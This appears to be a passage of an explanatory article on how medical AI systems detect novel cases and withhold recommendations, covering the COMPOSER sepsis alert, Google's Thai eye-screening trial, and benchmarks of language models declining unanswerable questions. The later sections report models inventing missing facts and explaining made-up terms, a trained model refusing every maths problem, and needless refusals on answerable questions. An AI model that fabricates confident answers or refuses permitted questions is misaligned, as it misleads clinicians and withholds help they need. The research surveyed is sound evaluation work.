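In a controlled trial, the check caught 18 of 20 deliberate mistakes and raised one false alarm in 32 correct tests. When Balachandran applied it to 24 standard pairs of image collections, it raised an alarm for only one, with CIFAR-100 as familiar and CIFAR-10 as novel, which is a difficult pair but does not contain the mistake. The mistake therefore seems uncommon in tests that take familiar and novel images from separate collections. The risk is greater for a hospital that makes its own test by relabelling one of its known diseases as novel.

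Familiar objects can also end up among the novel images, and a detector that correctly accepts one is scored as having missed a novel case. *Decodable but Not Detectable* cites earlier work by the makers of NINCO, who found that more than half the images in some widely used test sets showed objects from familiar classes. They selected NINCO's images by hand to avoid this.

Even without such overlaps, the label "far" can be misleading. De la Jara and colleagues took images from the four older collections and measured how similar each was to its closest match among 25,000 ImageNet photographs. A threshold that let through 95% of other ImageNet photographs also let through 94% to 99% of the supposedly far-novel images. The distance of these images from ImageNet therefore depends on how one measures it, although they need not be duplicates and a detector may still be able to recognise them as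 novel.

Published figures can also overstate performance because of how researchers choose a detector's settings. Anthony and colleagues chose the best settings separately for each kind of artefact, including which layer of the network supplied the features. This suited their purpose, since it showed that some ink colours remain harder to detect than others even when each colour gets its best settings. But a hospital has to choose one layer before it knows what will appear in the images. The choice of layer matters because with some layers red ink was no easier to detect than purple or black.

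### Testing a detector before use

These results suggest how a hospital could test a detector for its chest X-ray classifier:

1. **Decide which cases the system should withhold on.** The hospital should first measure the classifier's accuracy on X-rays from a new scanner or with pacemakers. If the accuracy is as good as usual, letting these images through is a success, even if a benchmark would call them novel.
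2. **Leave out one known disease at a time.** To use tuberculosis as a novel disease, developers have to remove it from the training data of both the classifier and the detector, and from the calibration set. If the detector then does unexpectedly badly, Balachandran's check can help to find out whether some tuberculosis cases remained. Zadorozhny and colleagues recommend this kind of test for patient records, along with tests on patients whom the developers had excluded from the original study.
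3. **Collect real cases of unlisted diseases.** A classifier trained without tuberculosis has three possible answers instead of four, so its results may not carry over to the final system. X-rays of sarcoidosis and silicosis from the hospital's archive would test that system directly.
4. **Change irrelevant details one at a time.** For example, developers can add bright and dark markers of the same size to familiar X-rays. If the detector finds only the bright ones, they know about a weakness that an average over all markers would hide.
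5. **Compare several kinds of score on local images.** The comparison should include at least one score based on the classifier's output and one based on its features, since either kind can fail badly. Developers should choose the settings with some of the novel diseases and report the results on others.
6. **Report each kind of novel case separately.** Every result should come with the number of cases and the share that the system lets through at the threshold it will actually use. If a detector catches all 16 of 16 novel cases, it could still miss up to 17% of such cases in the long run, at 95% confidence. If it catches 100 of 100, the limit is 3%. Wrong uploads need their own figure, because they are easy to collect in large numbers and would otherwise hide the misses on unseen diseases.
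7. **Repeat the tests after a change.** A new network, a longer list of diagnoses or a different scanner can change which detector works best, so the hospital should keep its test cases and run them again before the changed system goes into use.

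## What happens after a recommendation is withheld

When a system withholds its recommendation, the case passes to a person, who may be busy, in another town, or unaware that a recommendation is missing. The cost rule represents all of these circumstances with a single number, the loss from withholding, which the earlier examples set at 0.2. A sepsis alert in California and an eye-screening programme in Thailand show how much that number can include.

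### How COMPOSER decides that a patient is "indeterminate"

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early treatment helps, so many hospitals use software that warns staff about patients at risk, but these warnings tend to include many false alarms. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes an alert called COMPOSER that can withhold a prediction. It has three modules and runs every hour for each patient, using 40 variables such as heart rate, temperature and blood test results.

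**The first module** adjusts for the age of each measurement. A nurse may have just taken a patient's temperature, while the last lactate test was yesterday. COMPOSER first rescales each variable so that 0 is the average, then multiplies it by a weight:

weight = 2 × (1 − 1 / (1 + e^(−α²δ/24)))

Here δ is the number of hours since the measurement, and α is a number that the network learns for each variable. If α is 1, a new measurement has a weight of 1, a day-old one 0.54 and a two-day-old one 0.24, so the network treats an abnormal result more like an average one as it ages. The module then condenses everything into 40 features. Hospitals differ in how often they take measurements, and staff measure sicker patients more often. The weighting lets the network use the age of a result without relying directly on those habits.

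The second module checks whether a case's features are similar to those in the training data. It uses cosine similarity to compare them with two sets of reference examples, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without it. Each comparison gives a conformal p-value, which is low if the case is unusual for that set. If both p-values are 0.05 or lower, COMPOSER labels the case "indeterminate" and gives no prediction. Otherwise, the case goes on to the third module. For example, a patient with p-values of 0.03 for the septic set and 0.20 for the non-septic set would get a prediction, because 0.20 is above the threshold.

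The third module is a small network that turns the features into a sepsis risk between 0 and 1. A risk above the threshold sets off an alarm.

A conformal threshold of 0.05 should withhold on at most 5% of familiar cases, but COMPOSER withheld on at least 13.6% of non-septic cases in every group of test patients, including those from the hospital that supplied its training data. The 5% limit is not guaranteed because the reference examples were not a random sample. The team selected them by how much data was missing and how well the model had predicted them, with cut-offs chosen to give the best results. "Indeterminate" therefore means that a record is unlike the good examples the team selected. The patient may have an unusual disease or may just have had too few blood tests.

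### Fewer false alarms, for more than one possible reason

Shashikumar and colleagues used records of 515,720 patients from UC San Diego Health and Emory University Hospital, about 92,000 of them for training. COMPOSER withheld its prediction in roughly 20% of the hourly windows for non-septic patients and 8% of those for septic patients. Because it runs again every hour, it withheld its prediction in every septic window for only 1.1% of patients with sepsis in the median group of test patients.

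The team compared COMPOSER with an ordinary neural network that used the same number of inputs. These are the results at Emory, which had supplied no training data:

| | Ordinary network | COMPOSER |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care: false alarms per patient-hour | 0.296 | 0.043 |
| Emergency: false alarms per patient-hour | 0.172 | 0.038 |
| Intensive care: share of alarms that were correct | 23.0% | 24.3% |
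| Emergency: share of alarms that were correct | 13.0% | 13.4% |

False alarms fell by 85.5% in intensive care and by 77.9% in the emergency department. In a 20-bed intensive-care unit, that would mean about one false alarm an hour instead of six.

The bottom half of the table seems inconsistent with the top half. If false alarms in intensive care fell by 85.5% and the number of correct alarms stayed the same, the share of alarms that were correct should have risen from 23% to about 67%. It rose by about one percentage point, so the team presumably counted alarms differently for the two measures.

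Shashikumar and colleagues attribute the reduction in false alarms to the "indeterminate" label, but the ordinary network also lacked the weighting by age and was trained differently. In intensive care, COMPOSER withheld a recommendation on 25% to 28% of non-septic windows and raised about 0.25 fewer false alarms per patient-hour than the ordinary network. Withholding alone could explain that difference only if nearly every withheld window would otherwise have produced a false alarm. A better test would be to run COMPOSER with its second module switched off and nothing else changed.

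The team also compared COMPOSER with the commercial alert UC San Diego was then using. In intensive care, COMPOSER had 78% fewer false alarms. In the emergency department, the rates were almost the same, at 0.047 per patient-hour for COMPOSER and 0.050 for the commercial alert, though COMPOSER typically warned earlier.

### Deaths from sepsis after the alert went live

UC San Diego began using COMPOSER in two emergency departments in December 2022. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compares 5,065 sepsis patients from the 23 months before with 1,152 from the five months after, and reports that the alert was associated with a 17% relative fall in hospital deaths among these patients.

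The observed fall was smaller, from 10.3% of patients dying in hospital before the alert to 9.5% afterwards. The 17% comes from comparing 9.5% with 11.4%, the death rate that a statistical model predicted for those five months without the alert. The model adjusted for the season, earlier trends and how ill the patients were, which is reasonable, since deaths from sepsis tend to rise in winter. But more than half of the estimated benefit is a predicted increase that did not happen. The 95% confidence interval for the absolute reduction was also wide, from 0.3 to 3.5 percentage points.

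Deaths fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals. Both started using the alert at the same time, so the study had no comparison group from the same months. Kwong, Nickel and colleagues add in *Integrating artificial intelligence into healthcare systems* (2024) that staff may have followed the alert more closely because they knew the team was observing them. HealthDay's *AI Model for Early Prediction of Sepsis Improves Outcomes* (2024) reports that several of the study's researchers co-founded a company that sells decision-support tools.

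Even if the alert saved lives, the study can't show whether withholding contributed, because every patient after the launch got the complete system. The benefit may have come entirely from the alarms. Nurses answered more than half of them by choosing "Will notify MD immediately", and those patients got antibiotics sooner. Fewer false alarms may have made nurses more willing to act, but testing that would require a comparison group of nurses using a version of the system that never withheld an alarm.

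### Later trials

No randomised trial of COMPOSER seems to have been published. UC San Diego Health (2026) describes a June 2026 study, but it was about using AI to give doctors faster feedback on their sepsis care.

The main follow-up, *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025), added a language model that reads the patient's notes in doubtful cases, where the risk score is between 0.5 and 0.75. The language model extracts signs and symptoms, and a separate calculation ranks sepsis against conditions that resemble it. The alarm goes off if severe sepsis is among the top five and the notes suggest a bacterial infection. Scores of 0.75 or above still set off an alarm directly.

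In six weeks of live use, covering 754 emergency visits, 58% of the new system's alarms were correct, compared with 25% for COMPOSER alone. Both detected 71% of sepsis cases. These were uncertain cases near the threshold, not novel ones, so the result offers little evidence about the "indeterminate" label. But it does suggest that a system could look for more information first instead of handing every doubtful case to a person. According to EMS1, the COMPOSER team was also working on letting the algorithm request more data when it had too little to make a prediction.

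Randomised trials have tested other sepsis alerts. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, describes one at a Thai hospital in which 68.4% of sepsis patients got antibiotics within an hour when staff had an alert, compared with 60.1% without one. In an American trial with 598 patients, an alert combined with a message to a pharmacist cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. Both trials compared an alert with usual care, so they also don't show whether withholding helps.

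A trial of withholding could use a design described by Critical Care Reviews, in which the same sepsis alert ran on all wards but was hidden on some. For COMPOSER, staff on every ward would see the alarms, but the second module would be switched on in only some wards. The trial would have to be very large. The trial with hidden alerts needed 65,250 patients to detect a fall in deaths of less than one percentage point, and withholding probably has an even smaller effect on deaths because it affects only a minority of COMPOSER's predictions.

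### One image in five

The eye-screening system in Thailand shows the drawbacks of withholding a recommendation more clearly. Diabetes can cause blindness by damaging the retina, but early treatment often prevents this. Nurses in Thai clinics photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to specialists elsewhere, who could take up to ten weeks to reply. Google had developed a system that detected the disease with over 90% accuracy and could give a result within ten minutes. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics that were trying the system.

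Google's medical AI system gave no result if an image's quality was too low. This check is not a novelty score, but the two are related because the developers had trained the system on high-quality images, and a dark or blurred image differs from those. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. The system rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to the MIT Technology Review article *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020).

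Patients whose image was rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for those who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Nurses were frustrated, especially when they could see no sign of disease in the photograph, and some spent time retaking or editing it. Slow internet added to the delays. Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* reports that each upload took 60 to 90 seconds.

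The nurses were probably right about many of these patients. Two screening programmes that did not use AI followed people whose images could not be graded. In *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland*, 3,567 people had ungradable images at their first screening. At the next one, 62% had no retinal disease, 10% had some, and 28% again had ungradable images. *Prevalence of diabetic retinopathy and diabetic macular edema* reports the later diagnoses of 799 American Indian and Alaska Native patients who had a full eye examination after their images were ungradable. Fewer than 3% had the most advanced form of the disease, and the rate of sight-threatening disease was not substantially higher than among other patients.

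So most of these people did not urgently need a specialist, but a clinic that ignored ungradable images would miss some who did. In Scotland, people with ungradable images were 72 on average, older than those with successful photographs. Older people tend to have smaller pupils and cloudier lenses, which make the retina harder to photograph, and they may also find it harder to travel to a second appointment. A hospital that reports only its overall withholding rate would not notice this difference, so it should also report the rate by age and other characteristics.

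Google's team kept the quality check as strict as before but changed what happened after it rejected an image. Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that an eye specialist now reviewed the ungradable images alongside the patient's medical records and decided whether a visit was necessary. Patients therefore no longer automatically missed a day's work when an image was rejected.

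### How people respond to a missing recommendation

The cost rule assumes that a doctor who gets no recommendation decides as well as one who never had the system. Experiments suggest that whether this is true depends on what the doctor sees.

One option is to show the recommendation with a warning. Shashikumar and colleagues cite an experiment by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, in which people estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. A message that a case was unusual helped participants notice and correct the model's mistakes. However, estimating apartment prices is very different from sepsis care, and the participants were not under the pressure of an emergency department.

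In *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection*, Park, Awadalla and colleagues tested a numerical version of the warning. They used models that assess skin cancer, lung sounds and Parkinson's disease, and converted a novelty score into a confidence score that users could understand. The score helped participants rely on results when it was high and disregard them otherwise. This is useful if the score is accurate, but the detectors described earlier miss many near-novel cases. When they miss one, people who have learned to trust a high confidence score may be more likely to accept a wrong recommendation.

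Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021), in *Second opinion needed*, also favour keeping the recommendation available. They see withholding as a way to ask a medical expert for a second look, and write that its purpose "is not to obscure the model's output". A doctor might learn something from a doubtful answer. For example, if the X-ray classifier suggests tuberculosis for the sarcoidosis patient, the diagnosis is wrong but is still a sign that the lungs look abnormal.

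An experiment by Elizabeth Bondi and colleagues (2022) provides evidence against showing people the withheld prediction. Participants judged photographs from wildlife cameras after an AI system had deferred to them, and they did best when they knew it had deferred but could not see its prediction. A likely reason is that a visible prediction influences people even when they know it is doubtful, and withheld predictions are wrong more often than the rest. This result is compatible with the apartment study, where everyone saw the model's prediction and only the warning varied. A warning may help even when the prediction is visible, and it may help more if the prediction is also hidden.

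Clinicians may also misread a missing answer. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2025) asked clinicians to diagnose hospital patients and choose their treatment. Inaccurate AI predictions made the clinicians less accurate, and hiding those predictions largely restored their accuracy. However, clinicians who learned that the AI had abstained missed more diagnoses and treatments than when they worked without AI. Some may have taken the abstention as a sign that nothing serious was wrong. If so, a message such as "not assessed because this image is unlike the training images" might work better than "no result", but a hospital would have to test that on its own staff.

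### Silence, a flag or a handover

A doctor who expects a recommendation from a diagnostic system will notice if there isn't one, but the absence of an alert normally means that nothing is wrong. In the 2024 study, COMPOSER's alert appeared only when the risk score was above the threshold, and an indeterminate patient gets no score. The alert therefore did not distinguish patients the model could not assess from patients at low risk. Shashikumar and colleagues had noticed the problem in 2021, when they wrote that it was not obvious how staff should treat the two groups differently.

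Not telling staff that a prediction was withheld is still defensible if they look for sepsis as carefully as they did before the alert was introduced. The danger is that they gradually come to rely on the alert instead. COMPOSER also limits the harm by running every hour, so a patient whose result is indeterminate at noon may well get a prediction at one o'clock, whereas an X-ray classifier usually runs only once per image.

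A flag would remove the ambiguity but add messages. COMPOSER withheld its recommendation on roughly 15% of non-septic windows in emergency departments. In a department with 20 beds, flagging each of these windows as "indeterminate" would send nurses about three messages an hour, compared with about one an hour from the remaining false alarms. A more selective rule could flag a patient only after several indeterminate hours in a row. Shashikumar and colleagues suggest separating indeterminate cases by risk score and by how much data is missing, so that the message can include something to do. If a blood test is missing, for instance, the nurse could order it.

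A handover requires a particular person to deal with the case. The 2024 study by Boussina and colleagues gives some idea of how this can work, although its handovers began with an alert rather than a withheld prediction. They sent the alert to nurses because an emergency doctor may have 15 to 20 patients and would see it only after opening the right chart. The nurse had to choose a response and could message the doctor from the same screen. Only 5.9% of alerts went unanswered.

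According to the team's statistical model, an 80-year-old man with typical characteristics would get antibiotics 7.7 hours after arrival if the nurse chose to notify the doctor, and 14.5 hours after arrival if the nurse suspected no infection. Much of that gap must come from differences between the patients, since nurses presumably notified doctors about those who looked most ill. The low rate of unanswered alerts is better evidence for the design, because it shows that nurses kept responding over the five months.

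### When specialists run out of time

When a system withholds a recommendation, someone must also have time to review the case. Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists, and aimed to screen 60% of those patients each year. If a fifth of the 2.7 million people screened had to see a specialist because the system rejected their image, each specialist would have 2,700 extra appointments a year, or about 11 every working day. Reviewing the photographs remotely, as Google's team later arranged, would take much less time per patient.

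Delays can grow much faster than the number of withheld cases. Suppose a radiologist can review 12 withheld X-rays an hour and 9 arrive. In the simplest queueing model, where cases arrive at random and review times vary, the average time from arrival to finished review is 1/(12 − 9) of an hour, or 20 minutes. If arrivals rise by about 22%, to 11 an hour, the average time triples to 1/(12 − 11), or one hour. A new scanner that raises novelty scores could easily cause such an increase, even if the classifier handles its images well.

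The loss from withholding is therefore low when the radiologist is free and high when there is a queue, rather than fixed at 0.2, so a threshold that was right in the morning may be too strict by the afternoon. One solution is to fix the number of cases the radiologist can review and choose those where a review would help most. These are not always the cases with the highest novelty scores. The hand X-ray had a higher score than the sarcoidosis patient, but a receptionist can deal with it by asking for the right image, while the sarcoidosis patient needs an expert.

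The reviewer also has to do better than the system would have done. In the earlier hospital example, the threshold was worthwhile if more than 107 of the 535 withheld recommendations would have been wrong. But if doctors reading these cases unaided also get 107 wrong, the hospital has used their time without reducing errors. Novel cases are often difficult for people too. A general doctor may mistake sarcoidosis for tuberculosis, just as the classifier did, so the hospital should measure its reviewers' accuracy on withheld cases in particular.

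Hospitals can also use withheld cases to monitor the system as a whole. *Making AI Algorithms Safer*, by the COMPOSER team, proposes tracking the share of cases labeled "indeterminate" each week or month and updating the model according to a prepared plan if that share changes. This doesn't require confirmed diagnoses, so it can give an early warning. But the share can stay the same while patients change in ways the detector misses, so tracking it can't replace regular accuracy checks.

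### What the law requires

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews software that counts as a medical device. A 2016 law exempts some software that advises clinicians, if they can independently check the reasons for its recommendations. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images, such as the chest X-ray classifier.

Many sepsis tools have operated as decision support without FDA review, according to MedCity News (2026). In May 2026, Bayesian Health became the first company to get FDA clearance for an AI system that continuously monitors patients for sepsis. Its founder, Suchi Saria, said the company had spent years working with the agency on matters such as missed cases, alert fatigue and monitoring after launch.

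FDA guidance is not legally binding, and the agency has no general rule that a device must recognise novel cases or withhold recommendations on them. Shashikumar and colleagues note that the FDA does treat false positives and false negatives as key factors when it weighs a device's benefits against its risks. A withheld case is neither, so a developer could make a device look more accurate by withholding recommendations on difficult patients. Regulators would need to see the device's accuracy, the share of cases that received a recommendation, and what happened to the patients who received none.

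The European Union's AI Act treats most AI systems that are medical devices as high-risk. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limitations, remain aware of the tendency to rely on them too much, and override or stop them. Developers must also make the systems resilient to errors, and the Act lists backup plans as one possible way to do this. For medical devices, these duties apply from August 2027 at the earliest. Withholding recommendations on novel cases could help a developer meet them, but the Act doesn't require a novelty score or limit how many novel cases may receive a recommendation.

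The Act requires a hospital that uses a high-risk system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. That comes close to requiring a handover to a named person, but the Act doesn't specify how many cases one person may oversee or how quickly they must respond.

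## Language models that should say they do not know

A doctor can also describe the sarcoidosis patient to a language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and ask for a diagnosis. A language model learns from a vast amount of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), and it writes an answer one token at a time. It has no fixed list of four diagnoses, so it can answer "sarcoidosis" even if nobody added that label. It accepts any text as input, and its developers usually don't disclose most of their training data.

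This makes it hard to find questions that are certain to be novel. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids the problem by using a small model trained from scratch on simple stories written by GPT-4. Those stories should contain no typos, so adding typos to a story makes it novel. Ordinary novelty scores remain useful for narrow tasks. In an example from *AP-OOD* (2026), a model trained to summarise news articles receives a cooking recipe. Its developers have the training articles, so they can measure how much the recipe differs from them. Neither news articles nor recipes are novel to a general assistant.

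### Declining a question and detecting novelty

Researchers therefore usually measure whether a model declines questions it cannot answer. This differs from detecting novelty, which depends on how a question relates to the training data:

| | The model can answer | The model cannot answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar kind of question** | The usual dose of a common drug | A dog's dose, when the drug is prescribed per kilogram and her weight is missing |
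| **Novel question** | A sum whose numbers never appeared together in training | The side effects of a drug discovered after training ended |

A perfect novelty detector would flag the questions in the bottom row, and a model that declined perfectly would decline those in the right-hand column. Most tests of declining use questions like the one about the dog, so a good score is only weak evidence of how a model would handle questions like the one about the new drug.

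### What a novel question does to each signal

The simplest signal of a language model's uncertainty is the probability of the tokens in its answer, which resembles the classifier's top percentage. This probability can be low just because the model splits it between two names for the same answer, such as "tuberculosis" and "TB". It can also stay high on a novel question. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) show in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that learning to predict the next word makes errors unavoidable on facts that lack repeated support in the training data, but not on recurring patterns such as grammar. If a model writes a fluent 20-token sentence about an unfamiliar drug, and 19 tokens have a probability of 99% while the token that gives the dose has 10%, the average probability is still about 95%.

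Another signal is whether the model gives the same answer when asked repeatedly, with some randomness in its choice of tokens. Suppose ten attempts produce "tuberculosis" six times, "TB" twice and "sarcoidosis" twice. The entropy is 1.37 bits if these count as three different answers, but 0.72 bits if the two names for the same disease are grouped. If the model invents a different detail each time it is asked a novel question, the disagreement shows that it is guessing. But all ten answers come from the same network, so if it mistakes a new disease for tuberculosis, it may do so every time.

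Developers can also train a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal features to predict whether a question is answerable. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but still fail to decline the unsolvable ones. A probe could use that information. But like a detector trained on sample outliers, it learns from examples that developers chose, so it may miss a new kind of unanswerable question. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) describes a detector that needs no examples of unfamiliar text because it models how the internal activations change from layer to layer on familiar text.

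The model can also state its confidence. In *Jev in Medicine*, Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol for the probability of each option in 1,373 medical exam questions. For 93% of the questions, it gave its chosen answer a probability of at least 90%, and 86% of those answers were right. Of its 237 wrong answers, 180 were in this group. Answers with a stated probability between 80% and 90% were right only 41% of the time. The stated probabilities still helped identify more reliable answers, since the most confident half were about 94% accurate. But the same network produces both the answer and the probability, so if it mistakes a novel question for a familiar one, it may also give a wrong answer a high probability.

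### Training a model to decline

Finally, developers can train the model to say it does not know, though the usual scoring discourages this. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely used benchmarks that give no credit for expressing uncertainty. If a correct answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.05 on average, while "I don't know" scores 0.

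A simple correction is to give a reward c for declining, with 0 < c < 1. Answering is then worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above c. This is Chow's rule in another form, and c = 0.8 corresponds to the loss of 0.2 for withholding in the earlier examples.

Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, found that training with this reward can go badly wrong. With c = 0.4, a small model learned to decline every maths problem in its training set. Once a model almost never attempts an answer, it produces almost no correct ones for the training to reinforce. Their method, GracefulRL, instead maximises:

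(1 − c) × log(chance of success) + c × log(1 − chance of error)

The first term falls without limit as the chance of success approaches zero, which keeps pushing the model to try. Suppose c is 0.8 and the model would solve a problem in half of its attempts, but can't tell which attempts will succeed. The simple reward is then highest if the model never tries, while the new formula is highest if it tries 40% of the time.

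The team trained one model to follow instructions about how cautious to be. On problems from AIME, a difficult maths competition, the most cautious instruction reduced wrong answers from 79% of problems to 9%, while correct answers fell by only 3 percentage points. About two-thirds of the answers it still gave were right, up from about a fifth.

In its written reasoning, the model declined after it ran short of time, failed to recall a technique or found a contradiction. A new disease that looked just like tuberculosis might cause none of these difficulties, so the model could still give a confident wrong answer. Training can also make a model decline too often. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that chose "I don't know" for a question about vaccine storage labels, supposedly because it lacked context,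 although the correct answer was one of the options.

### AbstentionBench and the effect of reasoning

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, combined 20 collections of questions to test when models decline. More than 35,000 of the questions have no definite answer, and the collections also include answerable questions, so that declining everything is not a good strategy. The unanswerable questions fall into six groups:

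- questions whose answer nobody knows
- questions with a false premise
- questions about events after the model's training
- questions that depend on personal opinion
- questions with missing facts
- questions whose intent is unclear

Only the questions about later events are novel by definition. The team made some of the questions with missing facts by deleting everything before the final question in maths and science problems. Another language model judged whether each response declined to answer. It was right in 88% of the cases that people checked, so small differences between models may not be real.

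None of the 20 models did well on every set of questions. They declined to answer nearly all of one set of questions whose answers are unknown, but almost none of the unanswerable questions in MediQ, a collection of medical cases with missing details. Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones.

The team also compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models declined unanswerable questions 24% less often on average, and did worse even in maths and science. They often made up the missing facts. Their written reasoning sometimes contained doubts, but they still gave a definite answer.

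Those models date from 2025 or earlier, and later evidence about reasoning is mixed. *CLEAR* (2026) tested 17 models on medical questions and found that step-by-step reasoning made most of them better at declining to answer. But *AbstentionBench* mainly examined the effect of training a model to reason, while *CLEAR* compared answers with and without reasoning and listed declining as an option. The problem may therefore lie in training that rewards only correct answers, and not in reasoning itself.

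GracefulRL offers some support for this explanation. Arora and colleagues trained their model only on maths, then tested it on a sample from AbstentionBench. They measured its F1 score, which combines the share of unanswerable questions that the model declined with the share of its refusals that were justified. The model scored 0.68 with the most cautious instruction, compared with 0.59 for an ordinary model of the same size. However, a model that declined every question would score about 0.62, so the result is less impressive than it looks. The benchmark also counts it as a mistake when a model declines an answerable question that is too hard for it, although a doctor would often want it to decline.

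### Medical questions without a right answer

MetaMedQA, which Maxime Griot and colleagues published in 2025, consists of 1,373 questions in the style of American medical exams. Each has four ordinary options plus "None of the above" and "I don't know or cannot answer". The correct choice is "None of the above" for 115 questions and "I don't know or cannot answer" for 162. Those 162 include 100 questions about an organ that does not exist, as well as badly formed questions.

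With an ordinary prompt, GPT-4o chose "I don't know" for only 3.7% of those 162 questions. When Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho tested GPT-6 Sol in September 2026, the results were:

| Correct choice | Questions | GPT-6 Sol was right |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary option | 1,096 | 94.6% |
| "None of the above" | 115 | 73.9% |
| "I don't know or cannot answer" | 162 | 8.6% |

The newer model was very accurate on ordinary questions but only slightly better than GPT-4o at choosing "I don't know" when that was the correct answer. Questions of this kind account for 148 of its 237 errors. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) suggests that recognising a missing answer and recognising an unanswerable question may be separate abilities, and the difference between the last two rows is consistent with this.

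Models may try to answer unanswerable exam questions partly because exam questions normally have answers. When prompts warned GPT-4o that some questions might be unanswerable, it chose "I don't know" for 44% to 52% of the 162 questions. GPT-6 Sol received no such warning, so it might do much better with one. Warnings also helped in *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), which tested models on robot instructions they should decline, such as impossible or contradictory ones. The warnings raised the share that GPT 5.4 Mini declined from about 12% to 82%. A warning is easy to add, but one that lists specific problems covers only those its writers foresaw.

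Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho also tested Jev, a fast and cheap model that can only choose from a list of answers. On the 100 questions about the fictional organ, it chose "I don't know" only 10 times, "None of the above" 38 times and an ordinary option 52 times. Limiting a model to a list of answers therefore remains a problem even when the list includes "I don't know".

### Removing the answer or inventing the question

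Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, tested eight recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 194 questions based on Arctic research papers. Each question had two versions, one that listed the correct answer and one that replaced it with another wrong answer. Both versions included an option to decline. The second version resembles semantic shift because the correct answer is not among the options.

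Here are the results for five of the models. The second column is approximate and is calculated from the paper's figures for overall accuracy and declining to answer.

| Model | Correct when the answer was listed | Declined when it was listed | Declined when it was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 34% | 63% | 74% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45% | 36% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 40% | 41% | 48% |
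| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 56% | 6% | 10% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 58% | 0.2% | 2% |

Removing the correct answer made the eight models decline only 5 percentage points more often on average. Gaps in their knowledge cannot fully explain this result, although a model can't detect that an answer is missing if it never learned that answer. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol chose the correct answer 58% of the time when it was listed, yet almost always chose a wrong one when it was missing. ChatGPT Astra declined far more often, but mostly because it did so whether or not the correct answer was listed. No Arctic expert checked the questions, and the team used only one prompt, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere.

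*PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) came closer to testing novelty itself. Jung and Gonen created 62,411 terms and names by recombining parts of real ones, such as "hemophilia lymphoma", and kept only those with no match in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. When asked whether invented technical terms existed, Gemini 3.6 Flash wrongly treated them as real 6% of the time. When asked what the terms meant, it gave an explanation 42% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model, explained them 33% of the time, so newer models were not necessarily better. Specialised medical training helped one model but made another worse.

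Invented terms matter little to a hospital unless models treat them like real but rare ones. Jung and Gonen compared how often models declined questions about invented, rare and common concepts, across 64 combinations of model, prompt and type of concept. The rate of declining for invented concepts had a correlation of 0.78 with the rate for rare concepts and 0.31 with the rate for common ones. This suggests that a model that readily explains an invented disease may also make things up about a rare real one. But the models that declined most on invented concepts also tended to decline more on common ones, so some of their success came from general caution.

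### Fewer failures, or failures that are harder to notice

One view is that broad knowledge removes much of the old brittleness, as CYC's builders had hoped. The best evidence for this comes from difficult diagnoses. GPT-6 Sol chose the correct diagnosis in 82% of 915 cases based on published case reports, and in 28 of 34 case challenges from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, where an average of 31% of readers' votes went to the correct option. Many of these patients would have been outside the scope of MYCIN or a classifier with four answers.

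These results probably overstate how well the model would do with new patients. The diagnoses were publicly available, so they may have been in its training data, and the correct one was always among the options. On the same collection of case reports, an older model, o1, was right 62% of the time with options but only 31% without them. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) warns that even very large models are still limited by their training data and can be confidently wrong about rare cases.

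The other view is that the remaining failures are harder to notice. MYCIN rejected the name of an unknown bacterium, whereas a language model may describe a disease that does not exist or silently replace an unfamiliar term with a similar one. In Jung and Gonen's example, a model asked about "deathinducing excitation" might instead explain the death-inducing signaling complex, a real group of proteins. They also checked 64 responses that declined to answer and found that 11 contained false information about something else.

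Web search can help because a search for an invented term often finds nothing, and the model then declines to answer. It can also find information published after training ended. But a search for a rare term may return a few results that the model misinterprets, and a hospital may not allow searches that could reveal details about patients.

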